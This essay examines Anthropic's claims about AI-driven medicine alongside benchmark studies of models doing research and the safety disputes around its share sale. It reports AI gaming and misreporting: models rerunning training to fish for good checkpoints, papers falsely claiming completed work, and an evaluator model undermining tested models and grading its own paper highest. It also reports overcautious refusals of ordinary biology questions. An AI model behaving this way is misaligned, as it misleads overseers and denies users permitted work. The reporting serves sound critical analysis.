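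But checking a proof is very different from testing a drug. A model searching for a proof can produce thousands of wrong arguments without hurting anyone, because Lean rejects them. Claude tried its 650 ideas for the August result in about 36 hours. Testing 650 drugs in trials of 200 patients each would require 130,000 people and take years, and drugs that didn't work would probably harm some of the patients.

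A proof is also final in a way that a drug trial is not. Three points and a short calculation were enough to refute the Jacobian conjecture. One patient's recovery after taking a drug is little evidence that the drug works, because the patient might have recovered anyway.

Lean can check everything about a proof except whether it proves the right statement. Mathematicians confirmed this for Alpöge's proof in about a day because the statement was already in Mathlib. Finding out whether a drug developer has chosen the right target is much harder, because no existing reference identifies which target will cure a disease such as Alzheimer's.

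Anthropic seems to accept much of this. Its *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most of the recent discoveries made with AI have been in areas where checking is relatively fast, such as mathematics. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He was warning about AI that improves AI, but the condition also applies to medicine, where researchers can definitely test a drug, though only slowly.

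Mathematical skill should transfer best to the work drug developers do on computers, and should do least to shorten what Vas Narasimhan called the biological delay. How well it transfers to choosing which questions to study is a separate issue, because that choice depends on research judgement.

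## How well do AI models do open-ended research?

Claude can now choose computing experiments more efficiently than human experts if someone else sets the problem and supplies a way to score the answers. Models do much worse when they have to invent a method or decide what counts as an answer. In several 2026 tests, models did most of the technical work of a research project, but the results fell short of what experts would accept.

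Amodei's medical forecast requires AI that can help people pursue their own ideas and also make major discoveries, which is harder. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring "research taste", divides it into strategic and tactical taste. Strategic taste means choosing a good problem and noticing when an odd result deserves attention. Tactical taste means designing experiments that can distinguish between rival explanations, and interpreting the results. Models have done best in tests of tactical taste.

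### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models and people on eight AI research problems. The problems are secret, but the paper describes a similar one. The researcher has about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million to train a small language model on. The score depends on how well that model predicts unseen text, with each language counting equally. The pool contains over 100 times as much Chinese as Zulu, so the researcher has to decide, for example, how often to repeat the Zulu text.

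The model being tested only describes experiments and reads the reports. A second AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. This division is meant to separate judgement from programming skill. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a processor widely used to train AI, and can last at most five days.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same budgets and the same programming agent, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The comparison between a model and an expert is

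compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs ÷ computing time the model needs, for the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it probably beat the experts, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. At least two experts tried each problem and the best attempt set the standard, so Opus 5.5 was measured against the best of about three people on each problem rather than the best of all 24. It refused to do one of the eight problems. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, including their pay.

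Having a clean score helped the models a lot. When Jaffe and Sherburn tested models on four of the problems without showing them the scores or how the scoring worked, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts it was compared with had seen their scores. But scientists often have to work out their own measure of progress, so the version without scores is closer to most research.

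Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn had another Claude model check 540 of the final answers for new ideas. Most adjusted or combined known methods, and none had a component that was new to the literature, but none of the experts' answers did either. Opus 5.5 therefore won at research that didn't require a new idea, so its win is little evidence of whether it could have come up with one.

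### Inventing a method

The research group Epoch AI directly tested whether AI models can invent new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to find a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. The benchmark was SDPO, a method people had recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

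GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after accounting for the slowdown, and the gain seemed to come from methods that were not new to Sol. Fable 5's technique didn't help. Both models also reran nearly identical training to let random variation make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

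Two newer models probably had SDPO in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original, so the models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

Epoch AI's test set a hard standard because it used an invention that had already succeeded, and most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail. It compared the models with a published paper rather than with people who had the same budget and starting point, and it covered only one invention. The test shows that these models could not reliably produce a good new method on request, but it does not show how they compare with a typical researcher.

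### Running a whole project

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a model is suited to. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude, extra processors for experiments and full internet access. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading AI conference.

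They gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A second conference committee might reject about half of the papers that the first one accepted, but it would almost certainly also reject papers with scores this low.

The agents handled the engineering very well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, with very little technical help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

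The agents were much worse at deciding what to do. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both finished with more than half of their Claude budget unspent.

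Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach. Two of the researchers acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They recruited collaborators who disagreed with them and released the reviews. When they ran GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions in OpenAI's own software, the model failed in much the same ways.

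Epoch AI has also tried models on its employees' ordinary work, from designing charts to planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements for a human employee. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

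A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. However, these tasks lean towards things models can't do, because Epoch AI had removed a simple chart task that Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably.

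Anthropic's *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than chance.

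### Why these results can all be true

In *TasteVal*, a model got a score after each experiment and could win by combining known methods well. Fable 5 and Sol also had scores to work with in Epoch AI's invention test, but known methods were not enough. Kirgis's agents had no score, so they had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question and when to abandon an approach.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* similarly distinguishes shallow from deep improvements, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People have made deep contributions such as Muon, a new training method that cut the training time by 21%. In a separate task, an AI system made a piece of code for processors more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The experts who set that task said the system's strategy was similar to that of the best people but "executed better".

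Part of the difference comes from the age of the models. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8, which had a multiplier of 0.84 in *TasteVal*, so by that measure it was slightly worse than the experts. Opus 5.5 might have done better on their two questions.

Models can also have new ideas when they can check them, as Anthropic's model did when it proved VP ≠ VNP, so it is too strong to say that AI can only recombine what it has read. Models are weakest where they can catch their mistakes only through good judgement, as in much of biology.

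### Physics, chemistry and materials

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test outside AI research. They asked ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to the scientists' own papers. The 15 problems cover fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry and materials science. The scientists also listed what a successful paper would have to show, and the models could see those conditions. Nine models each wrote 15 papers, and none of the 135 met every condition.

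| Model | Honesty conditions met | Scientist's conditions met | Papers meeting all honesty conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 of 15 |

The honesty failures are the most worrying. Some numbers in 85 papers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 papers falsely claimed that work was complete. Many of these cases could be carelessness rather than deceit. Fable 5, for instance, left four of its planned experiments out of the program that launched them. It then built its completeness check from the same faulty list, so the check reported that all 41 runs were finished.

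The result of zero out of 135 makes the models look worse than they were. One missing file was enough to fail a paper, and 128 papers lacked some required file or record, while 83 missed the scientific targets. No human team attempted the same problems under these rules, so it is unclear how many people would have passed. An AI model, GPT-6 Astra, judged the papers and gave its own the highest marks.

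Models do much better when a scientist has already solved the problem. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Lee and colleagues explain that each task in the benchmark is a workflow its contributor has already run, with a known solution and automatic tests.

Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 found a new way to predict the structure of a whole capsid, the protein shell that carries some gene therapies into cells. With this method, the model accurately predicted the structures of 28 of the 34 capsids it attempted. If biologists find the method as useful as Anthropic expects, it would be the kind of invention that AI models failed to produce in Epoch AI's test.

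### Experiments in real laboratories

Few tests of research ability check the results in a laboratory. Claude's protein designs were tested in one, but people had chosen the targets and binding is easy to score, so that experiment is more like *TasteVal* than like choosing what to study.

Google's Co-Scientist had more freedom to form hypotheses. It proposed existing drugs and drug combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, which scientists then tested on cancer cells. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review, notes that experts guided this work and decided which experiments to prioritise. The tests are evidence for those proposals, but they don't establish that the system would choose well without experts. The same review describes ChemAgents, which physically carried out six multistep chemistry tasks and a seventh in a new laboratory. People had prescribed the tasks, so this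 tested the system's ability to carry them out.

Automated laboratories can also run experiments well but misinterpret the results. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, makes inorganic materials using recipes that software proposes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that in January 2026 A-Lab's researchers corrected their claims about how new the materials were and how well the syntheses had worked.

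Simulations of real laboratories show more closely how agents design experiments. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) compares agents' successful runs with the route an expert took. About 36% of the experiments the agents requested had no counterpart in the expert's route, and most of these were controls the agents designed themselves. Three agents independently devised a small pilot to tell a clot in the sample from a missing reagent. This is sensible scientific behaviour that goes beyond copying a protocol. But agents used a different kind of experiment from the expert's to help support a key finding in only 16 of 104 successful runs. The simulation also limits what the test can show, because it can produce only the unexpected results its designers built in.

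AI systems have even less room to invent in real laboratories. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that existing systems usually choose from a small set of actions that people have defined, whereas scientists sometimes need a measurement nobody has made before. People also still judge whether a proposed experiment is feasible and informative, according to *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026).

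Skill at choosing experiments could matter more in biology than in computing because experiments take longer. If cell experiments take two weeks each and must be done in sequence, a researcher who needs ten instead of 20 would save 20 weeks. Scoring an answer in *TasteVal* usually takes less than ten minutes, so a model that makes a poor choice can soon try again. A biologist might wait weeks to find out that a choice was poor, and the result might still be ambiguous.

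The models' weaknesses would probably do more harm there too. Cells and animals vary a lot, so trusting a single run is dangerous. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that agents rarely check whether the thing they meant to test was the only difference between two groups. In a drug experiment, that mistake could make a useless treatment look effective.

### How fast are models improving?

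A forecast for 2036 is about future models, and some of these abilities are improving very quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Another year at the recent rate would multiply it by 16.

The quality of the models' final answers is improving much more slowly than the speed at which they reach a given answer. Quality has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, or increased about 1.8 times a year, with no sign of acceleration. Faster research would let Anthropic try more ideas, but finding an Alzheimer's treatment requires a better answer than anyone has now.

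The evaluator METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, traces this length from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in May 2026. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours and that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of these tasks involve software, and the 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers.

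Models are also getting better at open-ended work. Opus 5.5 met 80% of the scientists' conditions in *Into the Unknown*, up from 60% for Opus 4.8. The best average on Epoch AI's work tasks rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, if the two rounds are comparable. But Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to automation, because models may be meeting the easy requirements first.

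If models could predict experimental results well, they could skip many experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from *TasteVal*. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030. That would leave six years of Amodei's decade to use the ability in medicine, but only if it carries over from predicting the results of training small AI models to predicting what a drug will do in a patient.

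## Do the share sale and the risks of AI count against the plans?

The share sale is a good reason not to take Amodei's word for the medical forecast, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is wrong. The safety objections are about whether Anthropic should build such powerful AI, and hardly concern medicine. Most would become more serious if Claude turned out to be as good at science as the company hopes.

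### Promises made to investors

Kalinic reports that Gary Marcus said the roadshow video contained overpromises "that would have made Elizabeth Holmes blush". Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos and went to prison for defrauding its investors. The biotech executive Rami Elghandour said of Amodei's claims, "these are insane things to say in an IPO pitch".

The comparison with Holmes is unfair in one important way. She misled investors about what her company's machines could already do, whereas Amodei made a prediction, and a wrong prediction isn't fraud if the person making it believes it. Elghandour's narrower and stronger complaint is that some people may have paid more for the shares because of a deadline that many drug developers consider impossible.

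The New Republic's *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?* uses Amodei's own words against him. In 2024 he wrote that it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", Wall Street slang for promoting your own investments. *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, by Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati, reports that he also turned down a chance to do so earlier in 2026, when a director suggested a charm offensive that would stress AI's benefits in areas like drug discovery. Amodei said, "That's what people have done in the past." The roadshow video was quite similar to the director's proposal.

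A forecast from someone with a financial interest is weak evidence because he might well make it even if it were false. Suppose an investor gives the medical forecast a 10% chance of being true. She thinks a chief executive would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 80% if it were false. Hearing it should multiply her odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises her estimate to about 11%. The video therefore gives her no reason to lower her estimate.

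Amodei published the basic forecast two years before the share sale, so he didn't invent it to sell shares. But he gave investors the boldest version in the roadshow video, and made milder claims both before it and on the first day of trading. This suggests the sale affected how he presented the forecast more than whether he believed it.

### How the science could make money

Even if AI cures most diseases, Anthropic's shareholders won't necessarily profit. The company can charge drugmakers and laboratories for using Claude, and it might one day license its own drugs. According to Anthropic, it is also a core partner in the Genesis Mission, a multi-billion-dollar effort by the US government and industry to speed up American science with AI.

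Malik Ahmed Khan, the Morningstar analyst who thinks Anthropic hasn't yet worked out how medicine will become lucrative, nonetheless told CBS News that shortening any part of drug development is very valuable. He expects that Eli Lilly, for example, would pay "hundreds of millions or billions of dollars" to make its arthritis drug 2% better.

That is the most a drugmaker might pay. If OpenAI or Google could offer the same improvement, competition would push the price down and Lilly would keep most of the gain. Anthropic would do best if only Claude could do the job, or if its contracts gave it a share of drug sales.

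Only large sums would also matter to a company of this size. Exame (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, so a $1 billion contract would equal about 3% of that. Anthropic's own muscular dystrophy drugs can't earn much soon either, since the first won't be ready for human trials before late 2028.

Khan also said that a company that helps to cure a long-standing disease would gain "a ton more trust" from the public, which could help Anthropic sell its other products even if the cure itself made no money. But if the deadline passes and the diseases are still common, the promise could instead reduce the public's trust in Anthropic.

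### The statement of 18 November

The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* and released it the day before trading began. The signatories object to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They accuse Anthropic of racing to build such AI first while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. They also say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

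About 90 people had signed by the end of the first day, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," Dan Hendrycks, the Center's executive director, said in a written statement (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

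Some signatories have their own interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and Mary Rasenberger runs the Authors Guild, which is involved in disputes over using books to train AI. Other critics of Anthropic didn't sign. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the wording was too strong, and Hendrycks said some organisations agreed privately but feared losing funding or damaging relationships.

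The statement doesn't mention medicine, biology or mathematics, although Alto Adige discusses it in an article about scientific scepticism and many scientists signed it. About a dozen signatories are mathematicians, including the Fields medallists Peter Scholze, James Maynard and David Mumford. The geneticist George Church and the biomolecular engineer David Haussler signed too. Their signatures are evidence that they distrust Anthropic on safety, but not that they think Claude is bad at their subjects. Marcus, another signatory, is an exception because he had also criticised the medical claims.

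A person can also oppose self-improving AI and still want AI to help science. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the first day of trading. According to The Standard, he told AFP that Anthropic should refuse to build self-improving AI, but he supports AI overall.

### What changed in February

The charge about weakened pledges rests mainly on a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, published in 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

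Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide measures are more demanding, and Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It also thought it might be unable to meet the toughest requirements alone. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible".

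The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic gave up the promise before anyone had tested it, and admitted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". A promise to stop only if everyone else stops is also worth much less to the public, because the original promise was meant to hold even when stopping put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

Anthropic replaced the commitment with a promise to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also promised to publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them. Exame reports that Anthropic will consider delaying development if it is ahead of its rivals and thinks continuing would materially increase the risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the change was a U-turn.

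The signatories are right that Anthropic weakened its pledge, but "quietly" is unfair. Anthropic explained the change in a public post the same day, and news outlets reported it, including Semafor in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The change already matters in practice, because Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. That threshold concerns AI that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into a single year, and Anthropic based its statement on what it expects from future models. Its February plan for that point includes better security, closer monitoring of its own AI development and a risk report with outside review, but no automatic pause. Under the original approach, Anthropic would have had to stop if its safeguards were inadequate.

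The charge about racing is also well supported. Mint reports that Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and that Claude was contributing more than 90% of the company's code by September. People still direct most of that work, so it isn't yet the fully autonomous self-improvement that the protesters want to ban. But Anthropic presented the cycle as a commercial advantage, although the company also describes it as dangerous. The physicist Max Tegmark, another signatory, told investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

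The evidence on lobbying is more mixed. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic resisted several safety bills, including California's SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic asked for changes to that bill and then said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but never formally supported it. In 2025 it did support SB 53, a California law that requires AI companies to be open about their safety practices. The Center replies that Anthropic supports rules it can already meet and resists those that would limit its plans.

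A draft federal bill that leaked in October helps the Center's case, because it would have overridden some state laws on AI safety. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company wanted any such override to be narrow and would revise the wording. The commentator thezvi, who quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the draft's federal standard was too weak to justify overriding state laws.

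### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic argues that it can do more for safety by competing than by standing aside. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be careful. There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. But rivals could also conclude from Anthropic's February change that they needn't promise to pause either.

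In October Amodei answered a critic, Nathan Calvin, by listing choices Anthropic had made to its own disadvantage. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they included delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and filtering biology questions aggressively. Thezvi agrees that these choices disadvantaged the company, but thinks other considerations forced some of them.

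These choices are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety. They are weaker evidence that it would stop building more powerful models, because it kept building them while making all of these choices.

### Barez's objection

Fazl Barez of Oxford worries that the listing could undermine the slowdown Anthropic has proposed, especially if commercial pressure makes it harder to slow down when necessary.

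If Anthropic delayed a model while its rivals released theirs, customers might leave and the share price might fall. If the price fell, employees who own shares would lose money and Anthropic would find it harder to raise capital. Anthropic also has large bills to pay from its deals for $500 billion of computing power, which are on Calvin's list of criticisms.

Anthropic has some protection from its shareholders. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a public mission. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect most of the board even now that the company is listed. This makes it harder for investors to force out directors who support a pause, but it won't stop customers from leaving or shareholders from selling.

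Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February, while it was still private, and gave competition as the reason. The share sale adds to that pressure, but the February change is a reason to doubt that the listing itself will make the biggest difference.

Amodei has responded by asking governments to slow every developer down, though he opposes a general pause. He called for a slower pace in September, days after Coxon's resignation, and ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026) reports that other industry leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, did the same. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out a more detailed plan for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A developer might also have to wait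 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Such a law would address much of Barez's concern, because Anthropic wouldn't fall behind its rivals by obeying a rule that also bound them. Until one passes, the company is asking for a legal limit that it won't promise to keep alone. In October, Cimino said the ideas about pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language.

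The proposed slowdown would probably do little harm to the medical plans. If developers waited 90 days once a year for ten years, the delays in building new models would total about two and a half years. But scientists could keep using existing models, and drugs already in trials wouldn't be affected. Amodei can therefore consistently want both slower AI development and faster medicine, though a delay would do more harm if the cures depended on models that don't exist yet.

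### Biology questions and weapons

Much of the knowledge that helps people design medicines could also help them make weapons. A program that predicts whether a molecule is toxic helps chemists avoid harmful drugs, but someone else could use it to look for poisons. This is a particular problem for Anthropic, because it is trying to make Claude much better at biology while keeping it from helping attackers.

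The February policy deals with two levels of danger. At the lower level, AI could significantly help people with basic scientific training, such as an undergraduate degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. At the higher level, it could help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than Covid-19. Anthropic has had its main protections against the lower level in place since May 2025. They include classifiers, separate programs that check users' questions and Claude's answers and block dangerous content. Trusted users can get exemptions.

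Anthropic doesn't know how dangerous its models are in this respect. By February they passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing a test of knowledge doesn't show that a model could help someone produce a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were ambiguous. Slow experiments hold up safety research as well as drug development, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

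The restrictions became a public issue in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. If a question touched on a sensitive topic, Fable passed the conversation to an older, less capable Claude model. Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* reports that one user couldn't get an answer to a basic biology request, "Tell me about mitochondria". Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher at the Jackson Laboratory, said the model refused everything he asked, even "hello". He suspected that biology in his chat history had triggered the refusals.

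Even a very accurate filter would block a lot of legitimate work, because dangerous questions are rare. Suppose one biology question in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter blocks only 1% of the harmless ones. It would block about 1,000 harmless questions for each dangerous one. Fable's filter was much cruder. Anthropic said it had been necessary at first to "block most queries tied to biology work".

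In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post for Cremieux, an anonymous biologist argues that nearly all technology can do both good and harm, and that Anthropic hasn't shown that AI makes mass murder easier than other technologies do. The biologist adds that alarming claims may lead governments to restrict useful research, while people who want an unrestricted model could use a Chinese one within a year. Anthropic's account of its ambiguous tests partly supports the biologist, since it shows that the company lacks firm proof of the danger. But the tests don't show that the models are safe either, and one successful attack could kill a great many people.

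The biologist also argues that intelligence alone can't produce new drugs, because researchers have to learn slowly from real cells and patients. The same limit should make it harder to invent new weapons, but the protection is weaker there. Unlike a drug developer, an attacker doesn't have to show a regulator that a product is safe and works in people, and could try to copy an existing pathogen.

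Anthropic promised in June to reduce unnecessary blocking. It also planned to offer models like Fable "without these safeguards to the broader biology and life sciences community". This is a sensible compromise if the company can check who the users are. It will probably suit large drug companies better than students or independent scientists, who may find it harder to prove they are trustworthy. In October, Amodei was still defending the strict filtering as a costly safety measure.

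### If the scientific forecasts proved right

If the four illnesses were things of the past by late 2036, the accusation that Amodei overpromised would be wrong. The business question could remain, because drugmakers or a rival AI company might earn most of the money.

The charges about the safety policy and lobbying would be unaffected, since they concern things Anthropic has already done. Barez's worry would become stronger, because a company that earned billions from medical research would have even more to lose by slowing down, and patients waiting for treatments might oppose a pause too.

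The risk of misuse would also grow, because a model that could help cure most diseases would contain far more knowledge of biology than today's models. Better medicine, such as vaccines developed faster, would provide some defence. Wrongly blocking a scientist's question would do more harm too, because the model could have given a more useful answer.

If the plans succeed, Anthropic would have its best argument against slowing down, that people would die waiting for cures. Critics such as Coxon could reply that Anthropic should keep using Claude to find drugs and stop using it to build its successors. Whether that would be enough depends on how much of the medical work needs better models than today's.
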